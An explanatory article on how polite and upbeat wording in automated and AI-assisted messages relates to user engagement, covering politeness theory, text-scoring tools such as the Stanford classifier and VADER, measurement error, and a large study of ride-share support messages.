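# Polite and upbeat wording in automated and AI-assisted messages: its effect on user engagement and the risk of manipulation

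## What are politeness and positivity, and why might they change what a reader does?

In linguistics, politeness is wording that softens the effect of a request, a criticism or a refusal on the person who receives it. Positivity is an upbeat, cheerful tone as a reader perceives it. Software now produces both in bulk, through billing systems that send reminders, chatbots that word their own answers, and writing assistants that redraft emails that people then send. In most of these cases the tone can change while the request stays the same. A company might therefore ask whether a more polite or more cheerful message gets more people to open it, answer it, act on it or believe it. There is also an ethical concern, because wording that influences people without telling them anything new may manipulate them.

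Suppose a bank's system has to ask a customer, Sam, for one missing document. It could send any of these:

| Version | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Upload your proof of address by Friday. | 7 |
| Negative politeness | Sorry to bother you. If you have time, could you upload your proof of address by Friday? | 17 |
| Positive politeness | Hi Sam, thanks for sending your form so quickly. Let's finish this together: upload your proof of address by Friday. | 20 |
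| Upbeat | Almost there! Upload your proof of address by Friday and you're all set! | 13 |

Negative politeness avoids imposing on the reader, and positive politeness shows approval or closeness. Neither label is a verdict on quality.

All four versions are requests for the same document by the same day, but they differ slightly in meaning. "If you have time" loosens the deadline, so Sam could read the request as optional. "You're all set" means that no further step remains, which the blunt version leaves unclear. If more customers uploaded the document after the upbeat version, the cause might be that extra information rather than the cheerful tone. Experimenters therefore need to check meaning as well as tone. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents playing games of social deduction, used human reviewers to check both.

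### Face and the threat to it

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the most influential account of these differences in *Politeness* (1987). They compared polite speech in Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of southern Mexico), and British and American English. They found close parallels among the three languages and traced them to a shared motive behind both friendliness and formality.

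That motive is concern for face, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is a person's wish to be approved of (positive face) and to be left free to act (negative face). Many ordinary remarks go against one of these wishes, and Brown and Levinson call them face-threatening acts. The bank's request is one because it tells Sam what to do before Friday, which threatens negative face, and hints that Sam left something out, which slightly threatens positive face.

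A speaker can choose among several strategies for performing such an act. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates them with a sink full of dishes. The bald order, "Wash the dishes," is the most threatening. Positive politeness stresses solidarity: "How about washing the dishes for us?" Negative politeness stresses the hearer's freedom: "Could you do the dishes?" An off-record remark only hints, such as wondering aloud whether there are any clean dishes. Keeping quiet is the safest option. An off-record message to Sam might read "Your application has no proof of address yet." This leaves Sam free to decide how to respond, but Sam may not realize that the bank wants something.

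Brown and Levinson rank positive politeness as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes that speaker and hearer are close. "Let's finish this together" is natural from a colleague, but a customer may not feel close enough to a bank to welcome it.

How much politeness does an act need? Gotzner and Mazzarella (2021), in *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, set out Brown and Levinson's answer as a sum:

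W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is considered to be in their culture. As W rises, speakers become more likely to use a politeness strategy. Gotzner and Mazzarella give examples for P, D and R. Telling someone that their publication list is "not rich" weighs more when an intern says it to the head of department than when the head says it to an intern, and more between strangers at a conference than between office mates. Asking someone to proofread a grant proposal weighs more than asking them to check a 250-word abstract.

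For Sam, the distance is large and the imposition is small, though the imposition would grow if the bank wanted medical records. Power depends on the setting. A customer who can easily switch banks has some, while a tenant who gets the same message from a housing office has very little. Too much politeness can also sound odd. *Asking for help* gives the example "Would you mind perhaps just telling me what time it is?" Such a small favour does not need that much politeness, though a question about someone's bank balance would.

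The formula describes how speakers choose their words and has no term for what the hearer does next. Predicting Sam's behaviour also requires assuming that people who feel a threat to face become less willing to comply, which is plausible but needs testing.

Linguists who work on Japanese and Chinese have raised a different objection. According to Dimitrova-Galaczi, they argue that politeness in these languages depends less on a speaker's strategy than on correctly marking each person's social position. Even to say "Today is Saturday," a Japanese speaker must pick a verb form that signals the relationship. Japanese therefore has no neutral version of the blunt reminder to use as a baseline in message tests, so an English result may not carry over.

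It is less clear that the theory fits when a machine does the asking. *Influence of Social Distance Expressed by Driving Support Agent’s Utterance* applies Brown and Levinson's sum directly to an agent that advises drivers. Others think "face" is too strong a concept for dealings with computers. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) concede that this objection may hold for websites and applications, but they think the concept suits social robots better. A reminder email is surely closer to a website than to a robot. The critics' alternative draws partly on three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options, be friendly. A writer who followed those rules would write Sam much the same messages, so the dispute is mainly about why polite wording works, if it does.

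### Polite, positive, warm

Politeness, positivity and warmth often occur together, and studies sometimes treat them as one quality, but a message can have one without another. "We regret to inform you that we cannot offer you an account" is polite but not positive. "Send it now, it'll be great!" is positive and rather pushy. Warmth is a friendly manner towards the reader, which experimenters usually produce with greetings, praise and emojis. A warm message need not be cheerful, as in "I'm sorry, that sounds like a hard week". "Good news: rates have fallen" is cheerful but not especially warm.

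Politeness and positivity still overlap. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, count gratitude, greetings and favourable words as signs of positive politeness. Software that measures positive sentiment by scoring favourable words will therefore also pick up some politeness. Warmth is measured separately, with questionnaires such as the Robotic Social Attribute Scale. On this scale, which Kaptelinin and colleagues describe, people rate a robot on 18 items grouped into warmth, competence and discomfort.

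Who sends the message matters too. An automated message is one that a machine writes or chooses and sends without a person approving it. An assisted message comes from a person, but software suggested, drafted or rewrote it. In a laboratory experiment by Schechtman and colleagues, participants exchanged text messages with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room showed many more of the behaviours that build a relationship than those who believed they were talking to a program. If that holds for everyday email, the same polite words should count for more in an assisted message than in an automated one, at least while the reader assumes that a human chose them.

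### What a recipient can do

Engagement means what recipients observably do with a message: open it, reply to it, continue the conversation or complete the task. These are separate outcomes. Sam uses the sender's name and the subject line to decide whether to open an email, so the body can hardly affect that decision. Sam can reply "will do" and then forget, or upload the document without replying. In a support chat, a longer conversation may mean the customer enjoys talking to the bot, or that the bot has failed to solve the problem.

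A subject line can change one outcome without changing another. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 reminders with a plain subject line, and 400 people open them and 200 upload the document. With a cheerful subject line, 500 people open them, but still only 200 upload the document. Opens have risen by 25%, uploads per message sent have not changed, and uploads per opened message have fallen from 50% to 40%. People could therefore correctly report the same test as a rise, no change or a fall, depending on which measure they used.

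Reliance, unlike engagement, means following an AI system's answer or advice in a decision, whether or not it is right. Suppose Sam is opening a bank account, and a friendly chatbot wrongly says that a phone bill will do as proof of address. Sam reads the answer, thanks the chatbot and uploads the bill. Engagement is high on every measure, but Sam still has no account because the bank does not accept phone bills.

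### Why tone might work

One reason to expect an effect is that people may treat computers much as they treat each other. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others built a research programme on this idea, called Computers Are Social Actors. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded that people respond socially to machines even when they believe it is unreasonable to do so. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this habit mindless because people apply social rules without considering whether they fit.

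Their best-known experiment dates from 1994. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, marked it and praised its own teaching. One group then rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and another rated it on an identical machine in the next room. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does, and participants treated the computer the same way. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group.

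Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the two groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty, since the participants then used computers daily, but mostly for word processing and email, and had hardly ever encountered one that behaved socially. Heyselaar also suggests, as a rival explanation, that people today assume all computers share data and so were polite on both machines. Both new averages are close to the original same-machine score, which fits the rival explanation, but a comparison of two samples thirty years apart is weak evidence.

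*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still expects the effect for chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the early experiments mostly involved single encounters with fixed-rule machines, so they tell us little about a chatbot that remembers its user. If the effect depends on novelty, Sam's reminder is unlikely to produce it, because automated email is old and Sam has seen hundreds of examples.

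The 1994 experiment also measured how polite people are to a computer. This is a separate question from whether they do more for a computer that is polite to them, and the answers can differ. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people become less polite to AI over an interaction, faster than they do with other humans, but continue to judge polite systems more trustworthy.

Politeness and positivity might also work through liking, since people tend to do more for those they like. *Talking body* cites evidence that people preferred computers that flattered them. But enjoying a compliment may not be enough to make Sam find a utility bill.

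The third route is reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom to choose. They may refuse, stall or do the opposite, partly to recover the sense of having a choice. Reactance is closely related to negative face, the standing wish to be left alone, because it arises when a message goes against that wish. It gives a more specific prediction than liking does about which wording should work. "If you have time, could you" should reduce resistance because it lets Sam decide. Cheerfulness alone, as in "Almost there!", should have no effect on this account, because the order is still in place.

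Complaints about pushy software fit the idea. In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) surveyed 80 smartphone users about times when they disliked how an automated system spoke to them, then followed 11 of them more closely. They identified nagging and dictating as one of four manipulative tactics, all of which undermined users' sense of autonomy. Because the researchers asked about bad experiences, their findings show what annoys people, but not how common the annoyance is or whether annoyed users go on to do less.

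### Why it might do nothing, or backfire

Politeness makes messages longer. The philosopher Paul Grice held that efficient conversation requires people to be clear and brief, and to give enough information but not too much. The positive-politeness message to Sam is nearly three times as long as the blunt one and puts the request last, so the preview on a locked phone might show the thanks but cut off before any mention of the document.

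Repetition also weakens the effect. Sam may like the first "Almost there!" but ignore the tenth. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable with each conversation. A test that sends each person only one message cannot detect this decline.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues describe thanks and deference as ways for a speaker to take on a social burden that balances the burden of the request. A bank that sends "Sorry to bother you" to a million customers takes on no such burden, so a reader who thinks about it has good reason to discount the apology. Reeves and Nass would answer that readers mostly don't think about it. In their view, people can treat a machine as a mere tool, but doing so takes effort, and they stop making that effort when they are tired or busy. The effect of polite wording therefore depends largely on how closely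 people read routine messages, and that may differ between a two-line reminder and a long conversation with a chatbot.

Readers who do notice may take offence. Alberts and colleagues found that pleasantries put people off when the message was generic or the sender's self-interest was obvious. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, warn that an AI system may come across as cold or insincere if it politely hedges where a person would offer encouragement. In the Wikipedia requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied, readers judged even "please" impolite at the start of a sentence, where it usually introduces an order, but polite in the middle, as in "Could you please".

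## How are politeness and positivity measured in text?

The finding about "please" comes from the Stanford politeness corpus, a collection of online requests that people rated for politeness. Large companies send too many messages for people to rate them all, so researchers usually score messages with software. To measure politeness, many have used a classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained on this corpus. To measure positivity, they have mostly used tools that count favourable words, but these counts measure something rather different from positivity.

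### The Stanford politeness classifier

The requests came from Wikipedia, where editors leave them on one another's public talk pages, and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users ask for details or propose changes in comments. The researchers collected about 36,000 requests from Wikipedia and about 374,000 from Stack Exchange, and paid people to rate 4,353 of the Wikipedia requests and 6,604 of the Stack Exchange ones. To keep length roughly constant, they chose only two-sentence requests that ended in a question mark.

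The raters were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They imagined that each request was an email from a co-worker and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because some people use more of the slider than others, the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale, with 0 as average, and then averaged the five ratings for each request.

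Raters agreed much more often about requests at the extremes of politeness than about those in between. All five chose the same side of the slider for 62% of the least polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. A routine reminder from a bank may well fall in that middle range, where raters share too little judgement for software to learn much from it.

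The researchers then looked for 20 markers, most of them taken from politeness theory, and averaged the ratings of the Wikipedia requests that contained each one. These are some of the results:

| Marker | Example | Average rating | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate" | +0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | "Nice work so far" | +0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | +0.49 | 57% |
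| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | +0.47 | 52% |
| Greeting | "Hey" | +0.43 | 45% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | +0.36 | 53% |
| Favourable word | "great" | +0.12 | 32% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | +0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

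Thanks are a much stronger sign of politeness than favourable words in general. The averages for different markers can't be added together, because markers tend to occur together. For example, a request with "could" often also has "please", so each marker's average reflects both.

To build the classifier, the researchers kept only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests and trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to weigh features to separate two groups. One version used only the individual words in a request, while another also used the politeness markers. For comparison, three new people rated each request, and the researchers counted how often their average fell on the same side as the original rating. Random guessing would be right half the time.

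| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Words and markers | New human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |

When trained and tested on the same website, the classifier came within three percentage points of the human raters' accuracy. When tested on the other website, it fell 11 to 13 points short, even though both sites have volunteers writing to each other about shared work. Messages from a company to its customers differ even more from the text it was trained on. All these figures exclude the half of the requests in the middle of the politeness range, so accuracy on an ordinary batch of messages is probably lower.

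### Three messages to drivers

Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2020), in *Can You be More Social?*, applied the classifier to text messages that a ride-sharing company's support staff sent to new drivers. They printed three messages with their scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Score | Wording | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | "Please download the Partner app to confirm your account" | An order that begins with "please" |
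| 0.43 | "Hello", a question about whether the driver is still interested, then "You're so close to hitting the road" | The greeting raises the score, but the second sentence begins with "you" |
| 0.97 | "Hello", the sender's name, "Good news!", then "Could you please text me a clear photo of your registration" | A greeting, a favourable word, "could" and a mid-sentence "please" |

The reasons are inferences from the table of markers, since the classifier also weighs many individual words. A score of 0.97 is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a message belongs with the polite requests rather than the impolite ones. It does not mean the message is more than twice as polite as the one scored 0.43. A mildly polite message can score very high if its markers are unmistakable.

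The middle message is arguably the most upbeat of the three, but it gets a middling score because the raters were not judging cheerfulness.

These examples also show why a politeness score can predict replies partly for reasons unrelated to politeness. "Could you please" introduces a question, which invites an answer. The driver who got the top-scoring message had to text back a photo, so the task required a reply. The driver who got the lowest-scoring message only had to install an app and had no reason to write back.

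Every request that the raters scored ended in a question mark, but 53% of the support messages had no question mark. The classifier was therefore trained only on questions and then used to score reminders and status updates as well. Wang and colleagues describe it as almost as good as human raters across domains, but its results on unfamiliar text support only a weaker claim.

### VADER and word counting

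Researchers usually measure positive sentiment by looking words up in a list. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a popular tool of this kind, designed for social media. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 on which the raters agreed reasonably well. A word's valence is its average rating, such as 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

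Five rules then adjust the valences for context:

- Exclamation marks strengthen the sentiment.
- So do capital letters, if only some of the words have them.
- Words such as "very" strengthen the word that follows, and "slightly" weakens it.
- "But" halves the weight of what comes before it and adds half to the weight of what comes after.
- "Not" and similar words reverse the valence and shrink it.

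*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the amounts VADER uses to adjust sentiment scores. An exclamation mark adds 0.292, "very" adds 0.293, capitals add 0.733, and negation multiplies the valence by −0.74.

Suppose the bank texts Sam "Your photo is good." Only "good" is on the list, so the total valence is 1.9. VADER reports this in two ways. The first divides the message into positive, neutral and negative shares. Each neutral word counts as 1, and each favourable word counts as its valence plus 1, so "good" counts as 2.9 and the other three words as 3. The positive share is 2.9 ÷ 5.9 = 0.49, the neutral share is 0.51 and the negative share is 0. The second squeezes the total into a range from −1 to +1:

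normalised total = total ÷ √(total² + 15)

Here that is 1.9 ÷ √18.61 = 0.44. vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* gives the same figures for "The book was good.", which has the same structure. Small changes to Sam's message have these effects:

| Message | Total valence | Positive share | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your photo is good. | 1.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Your photo is good! | 2.19 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
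| Your photo is very good. | 2.19 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Your photo is not good. | −1.41 | 0 | −0.34 |

Adding "very" strengthens the praise and raises the normalised total, but it lowers the positive share because "very" counts as a neutral word. Greater length lowers the share even more. If the bank adds seven neutral words to "Your photo is good.", the normalised total stays at 0.44 but the positive share falls to 0.22. Wang and colleagues used the positive share, so a long message with a cheerful opening could score lower than a short one with the same opening. They controlled for message length, which should remove part of this problem.

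Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets that 20 people had rated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating, about the same as a single person's. It was better than individual raters at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, with 0.96 against their 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. They also tested it on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces, but not on customer service messages. People post tweets and reviews largely to express opinions, while a reminder to upload a document may not express any.

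Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), an older and simpler tool, counts how many words of a text fall into each of its categories. The version that Hutto and Gilbert describe has nearly 4,500 words in 76 categories, including 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. LIWC ignores how strongly a word expresses emotion, so "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" score the same. It also misses emoticons and slang. It remains popular with psychologists because it has a long record of validation and its word lists are easy to inspect.

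### Favourable words are not the same as a cheerful tone

Wang and colleagues found no ready-made tool for measuring positivity and used VADER's positive sentiment instead. The substitution can fail in either direction.

The bank's "Almost there!" reminder sounds cheerful but has no word like "good" or "great". VADER would probably give it a positive share of zero, because exclamation marks only amplify sentiment already in the words. The version that thanks Sam would score higher because "thanks" is a favourable word, though many readers would find it less cheerful. Conversely, vaderSentiment gives "At least it isn't a horrible book." a normalised total of 0.43, almost exactly the score of "The book was good.", although the first sentence is faint praise at best.

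Human judgements support this. Wang and colleagues built a program that wrote replies to drivers, with settings for politeness and positive sentiment. For each of 200 driver messages, three crowdworkers compared a reply at the original setting with one at a raised setting. When the politeness setting was raised, a majority of the three found the raised version more polite in 44% of cases and the original more polite in 13%. When the positive sentiment setting was raised, a majority found the raised version more positive in 28% of cases and the original more positive in 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet VADER's average positive share for such replies had risen from 0.15 to 0.26, so the program had learned to produce wording that VADER counts as positive but that people did not perceive as more positive.

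This was a small test with noisy judgements. The workers agreed only weakly about positivity, and Wang and colleagues suspect their instructions did not define it clearly. In the positivity comparison, workers judged only about 60% of the replies to be suitable answers to the driver, and it is hard to compare the tone of two replies that make little sense. Even so, the result does not support treating a rise in VADER's score as a rise in cheerfulness.

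Wang and colleagues also replaced VADER with LIWC in one analysis and got the same pattern, which they took as a sign that the measurement was not at fault. This check is weaker than it seems because both tools look for favourable words. If those words are a poor guide to cheerfulness, both tools will tend to make the same errors.

### Other languages

The Stanford corpus covers only English. Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDIP*, gathered 500 requests in each of nine languages: Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. They followed the Stanford method closely, taking two-sentence requests from Wikipedia talk pages in each language and collecting three ratings per request. They used original requests rather than translations because translation could have removed the features they wanted to study.

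They then trained a multilingual model on the English ratings alone and tested it on the most polite and least polite quarters of the texts in each language. It was right 89% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other nine languages, ranging from 67% in Russian to 87% in Hindi. Human raters were right about 90% of the time, and the model trailed them by at least ten points in six of the nine languages. Much of what marks politeness in English evidently carries over to other languages, but an English-trained tool would misjudge many Russian messages.

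Translating the messages into English first does not help. Srinivasan and Choi asked the language model GPT-3 whether each request was polite, and its accuracy averaged 71% on the originals and 67% on machine translations. For Korean, accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Korean, like Japanese, marks the relationship between speaker and hearer in its verb endings, and English has no equivalent.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high because Srinivasan and Choi used the same multilingual model to screen raters that they later tested. When recruiting, they turned away people whose scores differed greatly from the model's confident predictions. They screened raters because they could not personally check them in every language, but this method favoured people who agreed with the model.

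The raters also scored some English requests, but they agreed with each other less about these (an average correlation of 0.36 between two raters) than about requests in their first language (0.46). When a bank writes in English to customers who speak it as a second language, its tone will therefore probably come across less consistently.

### Language models as raters

Language models can score politeness and identify the politeness strategies a text uses, without training on thousands of rated examples. Zhao and Hawkins gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a fixed list of strategies with examples and had them label the strategies in 1,248 pieces of feedback written by people and other models. They then checked every label themselves and corrected those they thought were wrong.

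The checking mattered because the models sometimes gave the same words different labels in similar situations, and sometimes used strategies that were not on the list. Zhao and Hawkins compared sets of labels using a statistic that is 0 when both sets use every strategy equally often. GPT-4.1's labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.073, and Claude's by 0.026. The difference the study set out to measure, between feedback written by people and by models, was only 0.023. Labelling errors that affect both groups equally could cancel out, but a researcher could not know whether they did without checking the labels.

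Human labels are also open to dispute. Zhao and Hawkins follow Brown and Levinson in treating deference as negative politeness, while Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues count it as positive. Zhao and Hawkins describe their corrected labels as one of several reasonable readings.

A newer model, GPT Luna 5.6, still had trouble recognising hints when *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* tested it as a judge of Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. It matched the human label on 91% of 43 short messages from the study's own game, but the set included only messages on which both human reviewers had agreed, which left out the hard cases. On 135 examples from Zhao and Hawkins, it matched 70%. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record remarks (hints).

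The study attributes this to the fact that the people who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker really thought, while the model did not. Someone who knows that a friend disliked a recital will take "It was interesting" as a hint, but the words alone do not reveal the dislike. A more capable model would presumably face the same difficulty unless it also knew the background. Automated scoring is therefore likely to be most reliable for thanks, greetings and "could you", and least reliable for messages like "Your application has no proof of address yet", which leave the request unstated.

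The same study found that judging whether a rewrite has kept its meaning can be harder than judging its politeness. The two reviewers agreed on the strategy for 43 of 52 messages. They agreed on whether the meaning had survived barely more often than expected by chance, because one of them saw far more losses than the other. Both accepted the meaning of only 1 of the 13 off-record rewrites, which hint at a request. If hinting almost always changes the content, an experiment that compares hints with direct requests cannot isolate the effect of tone.

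### What measurement error does to an estimated effect

Suppose that polite messages get replies 50% of the time and impolite ones 40%, a difference of ten percentage points, and that there are equal numbers of each. A researcher sorts the messages with a classifier that is right 84% of the time, as the Stanford classifier was on Wikipedia. The group it labels polite contains 16% impolite messages, and the other group contains 16% polite ones. Their reply rates are 48.4% and 41.6%, so the measured difference is 6.8 points. At 67.5% accuracy, which a classifier trained on Wikipedia achieved on Stack Exchange, the measured difference is 3.5 points.

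This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to replies. If they are related, they can create an apparent effect where none exists. For example, politeness might make no difference, while questions get replies 60% of the time and statements 30%. If the classifier labels 80% of questions polite and only 20% of statements, and there are equal numbers of both, "polite" messages will get replies 54% of the time and "impolite" ones 36%. The researcher would report an 18-percentage-point effect of politeness that comes entirely from the difference between questions and statements. Controlling for question marks would help in this simple case, but the researcher would have to suspect the problem first.

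A larger sample does not solve either problem, and it can make a wrong result look more certain by narrowing the margin of error around it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) warns that even highly accurate classifiers can produce misleading results in this way. Its review of communication research found that scholars largely ignore the issue.

Correcting for a model's labeling errors takes fairly little work. Suppose a model labels 60% of 10,000 messages polite, and people then check a random 500. In that sample, the model labels 58% polite and people label 45% polite. The model overstates politeness by 13 points, so a better estimate for the whole set is 47%. The same correction works for estimates of effects as well as averages.

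*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents a more efficient way to combine model and human labels. It tests the method on the Stanford politeness data by estimating how strongly hedging predicts that people will find a request polite. Treating the model's labels as if people had supplied them could give badly wrong estimates, with margins of error that often missed the right answer. The new method instead asks the model how confident it is in each label and has people label more of the messages it is likely to get wrong. It then weights the human labels to correct for the uneven selection. The resulting margins of error were reliable, and the method needed over 25% fewer human labels than relying on people alone.

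Such corrections make the software's labels match those of human raters, but the raters may not have perceived a message as its recipient did. The Stanford raters imagined emails from a co-worker, and someone waiting for a bank to open an account may read "Could you please" differently.

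## Do polite and upbeat messages go with more replies and finished tasks?

The early large study of this question is by Wang and colleagues, whose messages to new drivers appear above. Five of the six authors worked at Uber AI, and the team had records of 4 million message pairs exchanged by drivers and support staff. Polite messages tended to get more replies, while messages with more favourable words tended to get fewer. Politeness and favourable wording each had at most a tiny link with finishing the task.

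### Four million messages to drivers

Before carrying passengers, a new driver had to agree to a background check, prove registration and insurance, get the car inspected, send a photo and pass a test of city knowledge. A staff member guided each driver through these steps by text message, sometimes for weeks, answering questions, sending reminders and passing on news. The process ended with the driver's first trip.

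For every staff message, Wang and colleagues recorded whether the driver replied within 24 hours and whether the driver completed a first trip within 7 days. They scored the message with the Stanford politeness classifier and with VADER, and then used regression to estimate how the outcomes varied with each score. The regression adjusted for the driver's age and city, the days since sign-up, the number of messages the driver had already sent, and the length of the staff message. These are the main coefficients:

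| | Reply within 24 hours | First trip within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +0.038 | +0.001 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Message length | −0.041 | +0.010 |
| Driver's previous messages | +0.068 | +0.053 |
| Days since sign-up | −0.105 | +0.104 |

Multiplying a coefficient by 100 gives the change, in percentage points, in how often an outcome happens when a score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This works because each outcome is recorded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and each row of the table is in standard deviations. If politeness scores follow a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation moves a message from the middle to above 84% of the others.

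A message that much more polite was 3.8 percentage points more likely to get a reply, or 38 more replies per 1,000 messages. The same rise in positive sentiment went with 47 fewer replies per 1,000 messages. Either change went with about one more first trip per 1,000 messages.

All four of these results are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. But with so many messages, almost any difference is significant. If about half of 4 million messages get a reply, the standard error of such a coefficient is roughly 0.03 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated messages to the same driver, so even a difference of 0.1 points is easy to detect. With 10,000 messages, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and the same difference could not be distinguished from chance.

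Wang and colleagues considered their results consistent with the idea that social language helps people complete tasks. The link between politeness and replies is about as large as the link between message length and replies, which is large enough to interest a company. The links between tone and trips are about a hundredth the size of the link between days since sign-up and trips. A company that sends millions of messages might still want one more trip per thousand, because changing the tone costs almost nothing, but it would gain those trips only if the tone caused them.

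### Questions get answers

The negative result puzzled the researchers, who had expected positive sentiment to go with more replies. They suspected that congratulatory messages explained it. Whenever a driver passed a milestone, staff sent an upbeat template such as "Congrats - your background check is complete!", and drivers seldom answered because these messages needed no reply.

To check, they removed messages with words such as "congrats", which made up about 5% of the total. They then ran a second check on only the messages with a question mark, which made up 47%. The table gives the change in replies, in percentage points per standard deviation:

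| Messages included | Politeness | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.8 | −4.7 |
| Without congratulations | +3.8 | −4.7 |
| Only those with a question mark | +1.6 | −0.4 |

Removing the congratulations did not change the results. Keeping only the questions reduced the politeness result by more than half and the positive sentiment result by more than 90%.

This pattern suggests that message type is a confounder, something that affects both a message's tone and its chance of a reply. As the three messages to drivers showed, messages with high politeness scores are often questions that need an answer. Favourable words are common in good news, which doesn't need a reply. Comparing all messages therefore partly compares questions with announcements.

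Some of the remaining 1.6 points may have the same cause, since questions also differ from one another. "Could you please text me a photo?" is a specific request, while "Are you still interested?" goes to drivers who may already have given up. Another possible explanation for the drop is that a question invites an answer however it is worded, so politeness may matter less in a question than in a reminder with no question. These records can't separate the two explanations.

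Wang and colleagues interpreted the second check differently. They stressed that the link with positive sentiment was still negative. They suggested that this might be because drivers find upbeat messages redundant and want to get on with the task, or because VADER's score is a poor measure of cheerfulness.

The first reason doesn't fit the data well. Drivers who found cheerfulness redundant should have ignored cheerful questions too, but among questions the link between cheerfulness and fewer replies nearly vanished. The second reason describes a real fault in the measurement, but the fault would produce a clearly negative result only if the errors were related to replies, and differences in message type would create that relationship. The original suspicion about congratulations was probably right but too narrow, because many messages need no answer and a search for "congrats" finds only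 some of them.

### What the controls leave out

Wang and colleagues adjusted for the driver's characteristics, hoping to make claims about the messages rather than the people who received them. But they did not control for which step the driver had reached, what the driver had just written or which member of staff was replying, so their controls are too limited to support those claims.

The missing step matters most for first trips. Suppose 20% of drivers who have just passed the background check take a trip within a week, compared with 5% of those still waiting for a result. If staff congratulate only the first group, drivers who get upbeat messages will be four times as likely to take a trip, even if the congratulations have no effect. The number of days since sign-up accounts for only some of this difference, because drivers move through the steps at different speeds.

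Wang and colleagues removed the congratulations from their analysis of replies but not from their analysis of trips. Leaving them in would make positive sentiment look more useful than it is, and the estimated effect on trips was only 0.1 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or slightly negative. Even so, they cited the trip result as their reason for making positivity adjustable in the reply generator they built next.

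The driver's last message matters more for replies. A driver who texts "Great, what's next?" is likely both to get a friendly answer and to keep writing. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, describe the same difficulty at a crisis counselling service that works by text message. A counsellor may use more positive language with a congenial client, who may also be easier to satisfy. A client in serious trouble may get a more sober reply and have a worse outcome that the reply did not cause. In their data, simple correlations often overstated how much a counsellor's behaviour affected the result.

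Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at how each counsellor usually writes across many conversations, because differences between clients then partly average out. For the drivers, this would mean comparing staff who are usually polite with staff who are usually blunt. The comparison would be fair only if both groups dealt with similar drivers. If the company gave its most patient staff the most difficult cases, politeness would look less useful than it was.

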